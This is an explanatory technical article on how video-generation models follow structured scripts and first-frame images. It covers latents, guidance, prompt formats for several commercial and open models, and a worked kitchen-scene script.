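# Generating synthetic video from structured scripts and a first-frame image, and how closely video models follow fine-grained control

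## How video models turn words and pictures into footage

A video model generates a short video from text, images or other inputs. Each call produces one clip, usually several seconds to 30 seconds long, which may be one continuous shot or several shots with cuts between them. The simplest way to use a video model is to type a sentence. People who need particular footage often write a structured script instead, with fixed fields for the setting, the objects, the camera, and the events and their times. Many also supply a still image as the clip's first frame. Adherence is how closely the footage matches the script. It varies a good deal with the kind of instruction, in large part because of how the models generate video.

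### Latents and denoising

A 12-second video at 24 frames per second has 288 frames. At 1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, that makes almost 800 million numbers. Many video models therefore work on a compressed numerical form of the video, called a latent. *Temporal Specification Guidance for Text-to-Video Generation* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes the design shared by two families of openly available models, CogVideoX and Wan. They use a network called a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses frames into latents and whose decoder turns latents back into frames. The latent still has a time axis, a height and a width, but all three are shorter, and a set of abstract channels replaces the three colours.

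Suppose an autoencoder reduces the number of frames fourfold and each side of the picture eightfold, and stores 16 channels at each position. The kitchen scene then becomes 72 latent frames of 90 by 160 positions, or about 17 million numbers. Each latent frame covers a sixth of a second of footage.

Generation starts from a latent filled with random noise drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in language models, takes in this latent, the encoded prompt and the current step number. It predicts a denoising direction, which is a change to every number in the latent that would bring it closer to a plausible video. A sampling rule moves the latent some way in that direction, and the transformer predicts again from the result. After a fixed number of steps, the noise is gone and the decoder converts the latent into frames. Developers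 train the transformer by adding noise to the latents of real videos and adjusting the network until its predictions remove the noise.

In this design, the latent contains the whole clip from the beginning. Every step revises second 1 and second 11 of the kitchen scene together, so the model does not generate footage second by second, the way a camera records it.

### How the prompt takes effect

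A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. The transformer also handles the latent as tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture at one point in latent time. Attention connects the two sets of tokens. The network computes a query for each video token and a key for each text token, compares them, and normalises the results into weights. The higher the weight, the more information flows from that word into that patch. This happens in many layers, each with several parallel "heads", so a single word can influence the picture by many routes.

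Attention weights can serve as a crude detector of when a concept appears. For a concept such as "kettle", Khare and colleagues take the largest weight on any of its tokens at each position in a latent frame, then average over all positions. Repeating this for every latent frame gives a curve of the concept's strength over time. The curve is only a proxy, because strong attention to "kettle" does not guarantee a recognisable kettle in the finished frames. Still, when they altered the weights during generation, the timing of objects and events improved, which suggests that attention influences when things appear.

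Attention by itself often leaves the prompt with too little control over the result. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced for images in 2022. At each step the transformer makes two predictions from the same latent: a prompted direction, which uses the real prompt, and a reference direction, which uses an empty one. The sampler combines them:

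guided direction = reference direction + λ × (prompted direction − reference direction)

λ is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the result is the prompted direction. Above 1 the sampler exaggerates whatever difference the prompt made. If the reference direction for one number in the latent is 0.2 and the prompted direction is 0.5, a scale of 6 gives 0.2 + 6 × 0.3, or 2.0. Raising the scale makes the clip follow the prompt more closely but generally reduces variety, and very high values can damage the picture. Suitable values differ between models, and providers usually recommend one.

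The reference direction can also come from a negative prompt, which lists things to keep out of the clip. The formula then pushes the latent away from those things and towards the prompt. Some commercial systems have no separate field for negative prompts. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* advises users of that video model to write exclusions into the ordinary prompt ("Do not do X"), where they become text tokens like any others.

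### Why clips differ and why events miss their times

Because each clip starts from fresh noise, the same prompt gives a different clip each time. A prompt for the kitchen scene specifies a few details, and the starting noise helps settle thousands of others, from the colour of the tiles to the path of the woman's hand. Users can sometimes reuse the noise by setting a seed, a number that initialises the random generator, but on a hosted service even this may not reproduce a clip. Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, the documentation for another of the company's video models, says that a seed "doesn't guarantee determinism, but slightly improves it". One good clip is therefore weak evidence that a script works, and adherence is better understood as a rate over many clips from the same script.

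Timing has a different problem. Suppose the script asks the woman to lift the kettle at 5 seconds. The words "at 5 seconds" enter the model as a few more text tokens. The model has to learn from its training data to link them to the latent frames near second 5, and captions that say what happens in a video without saying when would teach it little about that link. No component tracks which events have happened or delays the next event until the last one has finished. The sampling rule receives only a latent and a direction, and it doesn't check whether the kettle moves.

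Guidance cannot strengthen the timing in a prompt separately, because λ multiplies the effect of the whole prompt. If the time in the prompt barely changes the predicted direction, guidance has little to amplify. Khare and colleagues had to add a separate mechanism that scores the attention curves against a formal statement of the required order and times. With ordinary guidance alone, the five open models they tested met such requirements in 9 to 36 percent of clips.

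We can be less sure that this account applies to commercial systems, because their makers disclose little about the internals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the model as transformer-based, with native support for text, images, video and audio, but does not explain how it represents time. Google's instructions to users offer a hint. They say to state times in natural language ("After 3 seconds, a woman enters the scene") or as time ranges in square brackets, and that no precise syntax is necessary. In both forms the timings are part of the prompt, so the model may not follow them exactly.

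*AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 深眸财经, describes how people now ask general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 5.5 to write code that renders a video, instead of generating the footage with a video model. The code determines when each event happens, and changing a shot means editing a few lines. The method has become popular for motion graphics and explainers. Realistic footage, such as a woman in a kitchen, still requires a video model, so it is less certain that the result will match the script.

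### Text, first frames and reference images

In text-to-video generation, or direct generation, the prompt is the only input. If the prompt describes a woman in a kitchen, the model has to generate the woman, the kitchen and the light as well as the action, and it does so from scratch for every clip.

Image-to-video generation adds a still image that fixes the first frame, typically by giving the model the image's latents along with the noise. Because the image already sets the scene's layout and appearance, the user can focus the text prompt on what moves. Some systems also accept keyframes, which are images that fix how the clip looks at a later moment. The most common is a last frame, and the model generates the motion between the two images. With Omni, using the same image as the first and last frame produces a looping clip.

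In reference-conditioned generation, an image shows how a person, object or place should look without fixing any particular frame, so a portrait of the woman taken outdoors can guide her appearance in the kitchen. Several systems also accept short videos as references, and some accept audio.

The same uploaded picture can serve as a frame of the video or as a reference for it. If the user does not label the image, Omni infers its role from the prompt. Google therefore provides tags that mark an image as first frame, last frame or reference. For more complex requests, it also recommends stating explicitly that reference images should not be used as literal opening frames.

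A staged pipeline combines these pieces. For the kitchen scene, a writer or a language model first drafts the structured script, giving each event a start time, an end time and a visible action. An image model then produces a still of the kitchen at second 0, and someone corrects or replaces it until it matches the script, which takes less work than correcting video. The video model animates the approved still following the script, often several times, because each run starts from random noise and produces a different clip. A person, or a model that can answer questions about video, then compares each clip with the script and keeps the ones that match.

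### The main systems in December 2026

OpenAI no longer offers Sora 2, which it launched as its flagship video model in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app closed on 26 April 2026, and the API, which lets other software call the model, was due to follow on 24 September. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a plan to bring the model back. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), OpenAI was in talks with a start-up founded by the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora research lead Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The start-up would turn Sora into a tool for professional film-makers, but the two sides had not settled whether it would receive the model's weights. In early November, 深眸财经 still treated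 the revival as a prospect and named poor control as one of Sora's fatal weaknesses, since the model often gave random results that users could not reproduce.

Google offers two video models. *Video generation in the Gemini API* recommends Omni Flash as the default and Veo 3.1 for particular needs such as last-frame control and extension, although Omni has since gained both. The newest version, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, came out on 5 November 2026. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it raised the maximum clip length from 10 to 15 seconds, and *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a 30 percent price cut. Google's more detailed limits date from version 1.1. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* sets a maximum of ten images per prompt. The model card lists audio as an input, but the API did not accept audio references in that version.

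ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. It produces the longest clips of the group and, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), accepts by far the most reference material.

| System | Length of one clip | Inputs besides text | Longer footage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | Up to 30 s | Up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references | Repeated extension, to several minutes | ByteDance Seed |
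| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 3–15 s, in whole seconds | First and last frames; reference images; reference videos (in version 1.1, up to three of 3 s each) | Extension (in version 1.1, by 10 s at a time to a total of 40 s) | Oberoi; Google |
| Veo 3.1 | 4, 6 or 8 s | First frame; last frame, only together with a first; up to three reference images | Extension of earlier Veo clips, at 720p | Google |
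| Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX (open weights) | 5–6 s in tests | None in those tests | None in those tests | Khare and colleagues |

Seedance 2.5 and Omni 1.2 can generate the 12-second kitchen scene in one call. With Veo 3.1, the user must extend an 8-second clip or join two, and the woman or the room may change at each join. Veo clips that use reference images, or that are output at 1080p or 4K, must be the full 8 seconds long. Veo also limits prompts to 1,024 tokens, which leaves less room for a long script than Omni's limit does.

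Seedance competes with two other large Chinese systems, Kling from the video company Kuaishou and Wan 3.0 from Alibaba. According to 深眸财经, Kling had passed 100 million users by June 2026.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are now close to the best in visual quality. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a November ranking that placed one of them in the top three. The ranking is based on blind votes between pairs of clips. Viewers can prefer the better-looking clip even if it ignores half the script, so a high rank is weak evidence of adherence. On data-centre GPUs, Khare and colleagues needed about 45 seconds and 26 GiB of memory per clip for the smallest CogVideoX model, and 24 minutes and 109 GiB for the largest Wan 2.2 model. Researchers can read and alter the attention weights of open models during generation, which commercial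 interfaces do not allow. Much of the direct evidence on how control works inside a video model therefore comes from open models that produce shorter clips than the leading commercial systems.

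## Writing the script

The model fills in whatever a prompt leaves open, so a structured script records the choices that matter to the user. It covers the setting, objects, camera and events, and can also have fields for sound and for what must and must not appear. It divides the events into beats. Each beat is one event with a start time, an end time, a visible action and an end state, which is how the scene should look after the action.

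### The kitchen scene as a sentence and as a script

A one-sentence prompt for the kitchen scene might read:

> A woman puts a kettle on the stove and leaves, then a tea towel falls onto the burner and starts to smoke.

A model could follow this sentence exactly and still produce the wrong footage. The stove could be electric, with no flame to show that it is on. The camera could follow the woman out of the room or cut to a close-up of the towel. The towel might start on a hook or first appear in mid-air. The sentence doesn't specify which way she leaves or when anything happens, so the towel could fall in the last second, leaving no time for the smoke. She could also come back and put out the burning towel.

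The structured version settles these points:

> Format: 12 seconds, landscape, one continuous shot.
>
> Setting: A small home kitchen in the morning, with white wall tiles, a pale wooden worktop and soft daylight from the right.
>
> Objects at 0 s: A gas hob with a single unlit burner is in the centre of the frame. A wooden shelf is on the wall, 60 cm above the hob. A blue cotton tea towel lies on the shelf, with nearly half its length hanging over the front edge, above the right side of the burner. A woman in her thirties with short dark hair and a green jumper stands to the left of the hob, side-on to the camera, holding a steel stovetop kettle.
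>
> Beats:
>
> 0–4 s: The woman sets the kettle on the burner and turns the control knob. End state: a ring of blue flame burns under the kettle, and her hands are empty.
>
> 4–7 s: She turns away and walks out of the frame to the left. End state: the kitchen is empty and the flame is still burning.
>
> 7–9 s: The towel slips slowly off the shelf and drops onto the right side of the burner. End state: the towel leans against the kettle with one corner in the flame, and the shelf is bare.
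>
> 9–12 s: The corner of the towel darkens and grey smoke rises from it. End state: a thin column of smoke stands out against the tiles, and the kitchen is still empty.
>
> Camera: Fixed at eye level, facing the hob. The hob, the shelf and the space to the left of the hob stay in view throughout.
>
> Must appear: The towel on the shelf from the first frame; the flame before the towel falls; smoke that comes from the towel.
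>
> Must not appear: Cuts or camera movement; a second person; the woman after 7 s; steam from the kettle; text on screen.
>
> Sound: The click of the igniter, the hiss of gas and footsteps fading to the left, with no speech or music.

The scene would not work without several of these details. A woman standing in front of the hob would hide it from the camera, so she stands beside it. With several burners in view, the towel could land on an unlit one. The towel overhangs the shelf from the start because otherwise it would move without a cause. An object dropped from 60 centimetres lands in about a third of a second (√(2 × 0.6 / 9.8) ≈ 0.35), so the slow slip along the shelf has to fill most of the two-second beat. A full kettle takes minutes to boil, so steam within 12 seconds would be wrong, and a viewer could mistake it for smoke.

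### What the fields are for

The setting and object fields work best when they name things a camera can record. OpenAI's *Crafting a successful video prompt*, the guide to the now discontinued Sora 2, advises replacing "a beautiful street" with "wet asphalt, zebra crosswalk, neon sign reflection". It also suggests naming three to five colours to keep the palette stable, as the kitchen script does with its white tiles, pale wood, blue towel and green jumper. Positions matter most for objects used in a later beat. If the script doesn't mention the towel until 7 seconds, the model may not show it on the shelf before then.

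The preference for visible things also applies to the actions in the beats. OpenAI contrasts "Actor walks across the room" with a more exact version in which the actor takes four steps to the window, pauses, and pulls the curtain just before the clip ends. Counting the steps and adding a pause indicates how long the action lasts. Thoughts and intentions also need to be written as visible actions. For example, "She forgets the kettle" can be rewritten as a woman walking away from a lit burner, which a camera could film.

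An end state describes what should persist after an action, such as the flame that keeps burning after the woman leaves. It also gives whoever checks the clip a single frame to compare with the script. *VISTA* (Liu, Tang and Yen, 2026), a platform for generating first-person scenes, also gives every beat of a 12-second script an end state and specifies the visual evidence the beat must contain.

Exclusions are harder to pass on to a model. Veo accepts a separate negative prompt, and Google Cloud's *Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform video generation prompt guide* recommends naming the unwanted thing there ("wall, frame") without words such as "no" or "don't". Guidance already steers the clip away from whatever the negative prompt contains, so a "no" is redundant at best. In a prompt for Omni, an exclusion must include the "no". The user therefore has to word the items in the "Must not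 appear" field differently for each model.

A negative prompt also applies to the whole clip. The kitchen scene needs a person for the first seven seconds and nobody afterwards, so "person" cannot go in the negative prompt. The script can instead state the requirement positively by giving a beat the end state "The kitchen is empty".

Google Cloud recommends describing sound in separate sentences. Its *Best practices for generating videos*, which covers Omni and Veo, recommends putting a colon before spoken words and omitting quotation marks, because quotation marks can cause the words to appear as text in the picture. OpenAI's examples for Sora 2, however, put dialogue in quotation marks.

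The format field is mostly for the software that makes the request. In Sora 2, users could set length and resolution only through separate parameters, and OpenAI warned that writing "make it longer" in the prompt would have no effect. Stating the length in the script is still useful because the writer can check that the beats add up to it.

When the user supplies a first frame, the setting and object fields go to the image model that makes the frame, and the beats, camera and sound go to the video model. Google Cloud warns that describing the picture again in the video prompt confuses the model, and advises calling the person simply "the woman" or "she".

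### How published formats differ

Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) needed footage of household robots causing accidents for *HomeSafe-Bench*, which tests whether AI models notice danger in time. They had Gemini 3 Pro list possible causes of accidents, added causes from American hospital injury reports, and turned these into scene descriptions for six parts of the home. They then used a fixed template to convert each description into a prompt for Veo 3.1.

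The template has five headings: scene, action sequence, physical consistency, visual coherence and camera style. The action sequence is a numbered list of six steps: an initial state, the arrival of a person or a change, a trigger, the key action, its direct consequence and a reaction. In the template's example, a character on a bench tries to pet a robotic dog, the startled dog bumps into the character, and the character's book flies into a puddle. The template orders the steps but doesn't set their timing. Veo's longest single clip is 8 seconds, so the six steps would average 1.3 seconds each.

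Under "physical consistency", the writer states rules for the footage, for example that movement and gravity should follow real-world physics, or that a book getting wet should look realistic. Under "visual coherence", the writer specifies that the lighting and viewpoint stay constant. Pu and colleagues also had people review the generated videos and discard those that broke basic physical laws.

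OpenAI's template for Sora 2 begins with a description of the scene in ordinary prose, followed by labelled blocks for cinematography, actions and dialogue. The actions are a list of beats without times. For users who want tighter control, OpenAI's guide includes a much longer example for a 4-second scene on a railway platform, with fields for lenses, colour grading, lighting, wardrobe, props and sound. Its shot list gives exact times for two shots, from 0 to 2.40 seconds and from 2.40 to 4 seconds. Most of the extra text describes the look of the footage rather than the action, in which a train stops and a traveller turns around.

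Google Cloud's guide to Veo explains terms for the subject, action, scene, camera angle, camera movement, lens, lighting, pace and sound, and leaves the writer to combine them in prose. Google has also published a format for placing several shots in one Veo 3.1 clip. According to Jordan's *Google Just Dropped the Ultimate Veo 3.1 Prompting Guide*, a forum post that summarises it, each line starts with a bracketed time range such as 00:00-00:02, followed by a description of the shot.

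| Format | Events | Camera | Exclusions | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, for Veo 3.1 | Six numbered steps, no times | Own field | No field | No field |
| OpenAI, for Sora 2 | List of beats; timed shot list in the longest example | Framing and angle; lens and movement in longer examples | In the ordinary text | Dialogue block; background sound in examples |
| Google Cloud, for Veo | Prose; time ranges for multi-shot clips (Jordan) | Angle, movement and lens | Separate negative prompt | Separate sentences |
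| Kitchen script | Four beats with times and end states | Position, and what stays in view | Own field | Own field |

The formats reflect their different uses. OpenAI and Google write largely for film-makers, who care about lenses and light and can choose the best of several attempts. Pu and colleagues needed a particular accident to happen, so most of their template describes events and physics. The kitchen script is also meant to produce particular events, but it adds times and end states so that someone can check whether each event happened when it should. The open models that Khare and colleagues tested often missed the times they were given, so the times may not have much effect on the model itself.

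### Why models respond to detailed prompts

Video models can use long descriptions because developers train them on similar ones. Most videos on the internet come with little more than a title, which leaves out nearly everything in the picture. To address this for the first Sora, OpenAI trained a captioning model to write highly detailed descriptions and used it to caption every video in the training set, according to its 2024 technical report.

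The technique came from image generation. For DALL-E 3, James Betker and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained image models on mixtures of machine-written and original captions, and settled on 95 percent machine-written. They noted that a model trained on long captions may do poorly with a short prompt, because the prompt is unlike its training data. To fix this, they had a language model expand users' prompts before generation, and OpenAI did the same for Sora.

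Some developers also structure the captions. Tencent trained HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model from 2024, on captions that a vision-language model wrote in JSON, which stores text in named fields. The fields included a short description, a detailed one, the background, the shot type, the lighting and the atmosphere. Tencent then dropped and recombined fields to vary the captions' length and pattern.

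A rough test for any line in a script, then, is whether someone describing the finished clip would have written it. "A blue towel slips off the shelf" passes. "Movements should conform to real-world physics" probably fails, since it is true of almost all real footage and captions rarely mention it. A concrete rule, such as "the towel hangs limply over the edge of the hob", gives the model more information.

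Many services still rewrite prompts, often without showing the result. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a language model that adds visual description, camera motions, speech and sound effects to the user's text. The rewriter is on by default for Veo 2, but users can turn it off. They cannot turn it off for Veo 3, according to documentation from Runware, a company that offers many video models through its own interface. VEED's *How to Write Better Prompts for AI Video* describes a similar setting in VEED's online editor, which is also on by default and sends only the rewritten prompt to the model. VEED considers the setting helpful for short, loose prompts but advises turning it off for dialogue.

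Rewriting probably helps most with the one-sentence version of the kitchen scene, which lacks nearly everything a caption would contain. It is riskier for the full script, because a rewriter could add camera motion to a scene that depends on a fixed camera, or shorten the descriptions of the end states. The user may not find out, because Google Cloud returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, and the kitchen script has about 300.

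Users who rewrite their own prompts can get the benefits of rewriting and still see the resulting text. *A Googler explains how to "meta prompt" for incredible Veo videos* (Meares, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind engineer Anna Bortsova asks Gemini to draft detailed prompts for Veo. For image-to-video, Google Cloud similarly recommends giving Gemini Omni the first frame and an instruction, and asking it to write the prompt as an expert would. The user can then correct the draft before paying for a clip.

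### The evidence on length, structure and JSON

The makers' advice is based more on experience than on published tests. Google Cloud states that more detailed prompts produce higher-quality videos, but gives no measurements. OpenAI is more cautious, describing its guidance as suggestions learned from working with Sora 2 and warning that the model might not follow a long prompt reliably. It says longer prompts give the user more control and the model less freedom, so the right length depends on how much the user wants to decide.

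The right amount of detail may also differ between models. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to video models, quotes guidance from Google DeepMind that Veo needs precise instructions for the best results, while Gemini Omni users can be less prescriptive. The looser advice probably suits a user who wants any attractive kitchen better than one who needs the towel to fall at 7 seconds. In its Omni 1.1 documentation, Google still asks for specifics in image-to-video and says that "make it move" gives less compelling results than a description of the camera, the subject's motion and effects in the surroundings.

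The kitchen script differs from the one-sentence version in length, content and layout, so if it produced better clips, the extra content might be the only reason. To isolate the effect of layout, a researcher would have to write the same facts once as fields and once as a paragraph, generate many clips from each, and score them without knowing which prompt each came from. On a service that rewrites every prompt, even this test would compare two rewritten prompts. Liu and colleagues found that people preferred clips from their scripted workflow to clips from one-pass prompts, but the workflow included human selection, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the script.

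It is also unclear whether JSON makes models follow prompts more closely, as some users believe. The OpenAI and Google Cloud guides to Sora 2 and Veo use prose and labelled text in their prompts, and neither reports a comparison with JSON. HunyuanVideo's training captions give some reason to think that a model could handle JSON-like fields, though its developers also trained it on varied combinations of them. A possible drawback is that JSON puts quotation marks around every field name and piece of text, and Google Cloud advises against quotation marks because they can make writing appear in the picture. It is unclear whether JSON has this effect.

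Scripts are easier to check and edit as JSON before the prompt reaches the model. A program can check that no field is empty, that the beats don't overlap and that they add up to 12 seconds. It can also change one beat in a hundred scripts at once. It makes sense to store the script as JSON and convert it to labelled prose for each model, with the exclusions and punctuation that the model's maker recommends.

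### How much one clip can hold

The main constraint on the kitchen script is probably the number of events rather than its length, since it comes to roughly 400 tokens, well within even Veo's limit of 1,024. Google Cloud advises limiting a short clip to a single moment, because a chain of distinct events often leads to muddled or incomplete video. OpenAI recommends one camera move and one subject action per shot. It found that Sora 2 generally followed instructions more reliably in shorter clips, and suggested that two 4-second clips joined in editing could work better than one 8-second clip.

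OpenAI's and Google's own examples are more ambitious. In one of OpenAI's prompts, a robot taps a light bulb, flinches, drops it, catches it, lets off steam and speaks. In one of Google's, someone with a gloved hand cuts open the spine of a book, takes out a chip, hears a noise, hides the chip and looks up. Both sequences stay in one place, and each action leads to the next. Google Cloud warns against an example that moves a detective from a library to a car to a warehouse. Changing the location is probably more demanding than adding another action by the same person in the same room.

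By that standard, the kitchen scene is ambitious but reasonable. It stays in one room with a fixed camera, but it has five actions (the woman sets down the kettle, lights the burner and leaves; the towel falls; the smoke rises). The towel also has to start moving after the woman, the only person in the scene, has left.

Each extra beat makes it less likely that the whole clip comes out right. Suppose that each of the four beats comes out right in 80 percent of clips, independently of the others. All four then come out right in 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of clips, so the user would need to generate about 29 seconds of footage on average to get one good 12-second clip. Generating each beat as a separate clip and repeating only the failures would take about 16 seconds, even after lengthening the towel's beat to Omni's minimum of 3 seconds. The 80 percent is invented, and in reality the beats depend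 on each other. For example, if the burner never lights, the smoke has no cause. The calculation also leaves out the joins between separate clips, where the kettle, the towel or the light may change.

Longer clips don't remove this limit. Atlas Cloud now offers Kling 4.0 with clips of up to 30 seconds, the same maximum as Seedance 2.5. A clip that long has room for ten beats, but the model can get any of them wrong. Dialogue also takes up time. OpenAI estimated that 4 seconds would hold one or two short exchanges and 8 seconds a few more, and warned that long speeches were unlikely to stay in sync.

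When a shot keeps failing, OpenAI recommends freezing the camera, simplifying the action and clearing the background, then adding the complications back one at a time. The kitchen scene already has a fixed camera and few objects, so the next thing to simplify would be the first beat. The clip could open with the kettle on the hob and the burner lit, and the woman would only have to walk away.

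## Making the first frame and setting it in motion

In the staged pipeline, an image model draws the opening state of the script as a still, and a video model then animates it.

### Where the method came from

*Emu Video* (Girdhar, Singh et al., 2023), from Meta, split text-to-video generation into two steps. The model generated an image from the prompt, then a short video from the image and the prompt together. The researchers expected better results for two reasons. Captioned video datasets were typically about a tenth the size of captioned image datasets, so image models could draw a wider range of things and draw them better. Starting from an image also makes the video model's task easier, because it only has to predict how the image changes.

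For comparison, they trained a direct text-to-video model from the same image model, with the same data, number of training steps and trainable parameters. Both models made clips for 307 prompts, and five people judged each pair. The majority preferred the two-step clip for visual quality in 70.5 percent of pairs and for faithfulness to the prompt in 63.3 percent. The clips had only eight frames, so this is weak evidence about a 12-second scene with four beats.

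Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *HPSD*, tested a newer model, the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, with and without a first frame. They scored the clips with a model trained to predict human ratings. The first frame raised the average score for style from 3.10 to 3.27, for match with the text from 2.80 to 2.93, and for physics from 3.17 to 3.21. In both studies, the first frame improved the look of the footage more than its match with the text.

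Starting from an image has since become the usual way to generate video on at least one large platform. *FlashI2V* (Ge, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85 percent of Kling calls use image-to-video.

### How a video model takes in the image

The autoencoder of the open-weight model Wan, for example, has the compression factors assumed earlier (fourfold in time, eightfold on each side), but Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *VChain* that the first frame gets its own latent frame. An 81-frame clip of 832 by 480 pixels therefore becomes 21 latent frames of 104 by 60 positions. The first holds one frame of video and each of the others holds four, so a still corresponds exactly to the first latent frame.

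The image then enters the model as follows:

1. The software puts the still at the start of an otherwise blank video, as long as the planned clip.
2. The autoencoder compresses this mostly blank video into a latent of the same shape as the clip's own latent.
3. The software stacks the two latents, so that every position holds noisy numbers for the clip and clean numbers from the still. It also adds a mask, which marks the first frame as known and the rest as missing.
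4. At every denoising step, the transformer takes in the whole stack along with the prompt, and predicts a direction for the noisy part.

Without the mask, the network could treat the blank frames as pictures of something blank. Emu Video used the same arrangement with an 8-channel latent, so each position in the network's input held 17 numbers: 8 from the noisy video, 8 from the still and 1 from the mask.

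Wan 2.1 also passes the first frame through CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's output summarizes what the picture contains but is too coarse to use alone. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying and Solving Conditional Image Leakage in Image-to-Video Diffusion Model* that VideoCrafter1, an earlier model that relied on CLIP, lost many details of the image.

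The 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 uses a simpler design. According to Bu and colleagues, the software writes the still's clean latent directly into the first position and never adds noise to it. The model denoises only the later frames, using the clean first frame as context at every step.

The image also changes how guidance works. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance*, give the usual formula, which in the terms used earlier is:

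guided direction = direction(image, no text) + λ × (direction(image, text) − direction(image, no text))

Both predictions use the image, so the guidance scale λ amplifies only what the text adds. If the model would predict nearly the same video from the image alone, a higher λ has little to amplify.

### Turning the script into a still

A first frame has to show the scene before the action, in a state from which the action can begin. Bu and colleagues needed first frames for about 50,000 video prompts, so they wrote a template for a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, and sent the resulting descriptions to an image model. In the template, they instruct the language model to convert the action into a "static, ready-to-move opening frame" and to keep the subject, setting, style, camera angle, lighting and atmosphere. In one example, the video prompt describes a dog running across a beach, splashing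 through the water, shaking itself and lying down. The still shows the dog at the water's edge with its front paws just touching the waves. In another, a swordsman who will draw his sword stands with his hand on the hilt.

Huang and colleagues have a stricter rule for their first frames, which must show the scene before any action and must not foreshadow what follows. A man who will throw a ball holds it at his side. If a dolphin will leap from the sea, the image shows only calm water. The image may still make the event possible, so a glass that a cat will push off a table stands at the edge. Language models don't always follow this rule. In one of the paper's examples, about pouring acid onto a table, GPT-4o described the container as already tilted.

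The two approaches differ mainly in how far the action may have progressed in the first frame. In one of Bu and colleagues' examples, a woman who will walk down a street is already mid-stride. Such a pose probably helps with people because it suggests which way they will move. The stricter rule is safer for the objects in the kitchen scene. A towel already sliding at 0 seconds would probably fall long before 7 seconds, and a wisp of smoke in the still would mean the fire had started before its cause.

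The image prompt for the kitchen combines the setting, the objects and the camera position:

> A landscape photograph shows a small home kitchen in the morning, with the camera facing the hob at eye level. The kitchen has white wall tiles and a pale wooden worktop, and soft daylight comes from the right. The gas hob is in the centre and has a single unlit burner and a control knob on the front. A wooden shelf is on the wall, 60 cm above the hob. A blue cotton tea towel lies on the shelf, with nearly half its length hanging over the front edge, above the right side of the burner. A woman in her thirties with short dark hair and a green jumper stands to the left of the hob, side-on to the camera. She holds a steel stovetop kettle just above hob height, with empty floor behind her.

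The towel has to be in the still even though nothing happens to it for seven seconds. The knob wasn't in the script's list of objects, but the woman turns it in the first beat, so it should be visible too. The flame and the smoke come later, so the prompt leaves them out. The floor is empty so that the woman has room to move.

### Writing the motion prompt

Bu and colleagues wrote a second template for the text that accompanies the still. It asks for 80 to 130 words about the movement of things already in the scene, in a clear order ("first, then, finally"), without piling up praise for the picture quality. Their examples describe the setting again, which Google Cloud advises against. A version for the kitchen that follows Google Cloud on this point, and keeps the script's times, has about 100 words:

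> The camera stays fixed. From 0 to 4 seconds, the woman sets the kettle on the burner and turns the knob, and a ring of blue flame lights under the kettle. From 4 to 7 seconds, she turns away and walks out of the frame to the left, and the flame keeps burning in the empty kitchen. From 7 to 9 seconds, the towel slips slowly off the shelf and drops onto the right side of the burner, with one corner in the flame. From 9 to 12 seconds, that corner darkens and grey smoke rises from it. The kitchen stays empty.

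The best wording can depend on the model. In *NovaFlow*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) animated photographs of a robot's workbench with Wan 2.1 and got better results from Chinese prompts, which Wan's developers recommend, than from English ones. Their prompts also specified what had to stay visible throughout, for example that the hand should not cover the drawer handle. The kitchen prompt could likewise specify that the towel must stay visible.

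### Checking the still before animating it

A mistake in a text-to-video clip may disappear on the next attempt. A mistake in the first frame returns in every clip made from it, so the still deserves a careful look. In the kitchen, someone should check that:

- the hob has one burner, and it is unlit;
- the towel hangs above the right side of the burner, and far enough over the edge to fall;
- the woman has one kettle and two normal hands, and doesn't block the view of the hob or shelf;
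- nothing in the picture is smoking or steaming;
- the image has the same proportions as the clip, so that the software won't crop out the shelf.

Correcting a still is faster than generating video. In Huang and colleagues' pipeline, OpenAI's gpt-image-1 took 67 seconds on average to make an image and about 34 seconds for each later edit. The larger Wan 2.1 model took 14 minutes on a data-centre GPU to generate 81 frames (about five seconds of footage). When only one thing is wrong, editing is also better than making a new image, which would change the tiles and the woman's face along with the burner.

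### When the image overrides the text

A video model may keep the first frame's viewpoint even when the prompt asks for a different one. In *Exo2EgoSyn*, Mahdi, Fu and colleagues (2025) wanted Wan 2.2 to convert outside views of an activity, such as bicycle repair, into the view from the person's own eyes. They gave the model an outside view and a prompt asking for the first-person view, but the clip kept the original viewpoint. Fine-tuning did not fix this. They show examples of the problem but don't report how often it occurs.

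They solved this by training a separate network to predict, in latent form, how the first-person view would begin, and giving Wan that prediction as its first frame. Anyone writing a script can do much the same by making a new still for each viewpoint. In the kitchen scene, by contrast, the camera should never move, so a bias towards the still's viewpoint is useful.

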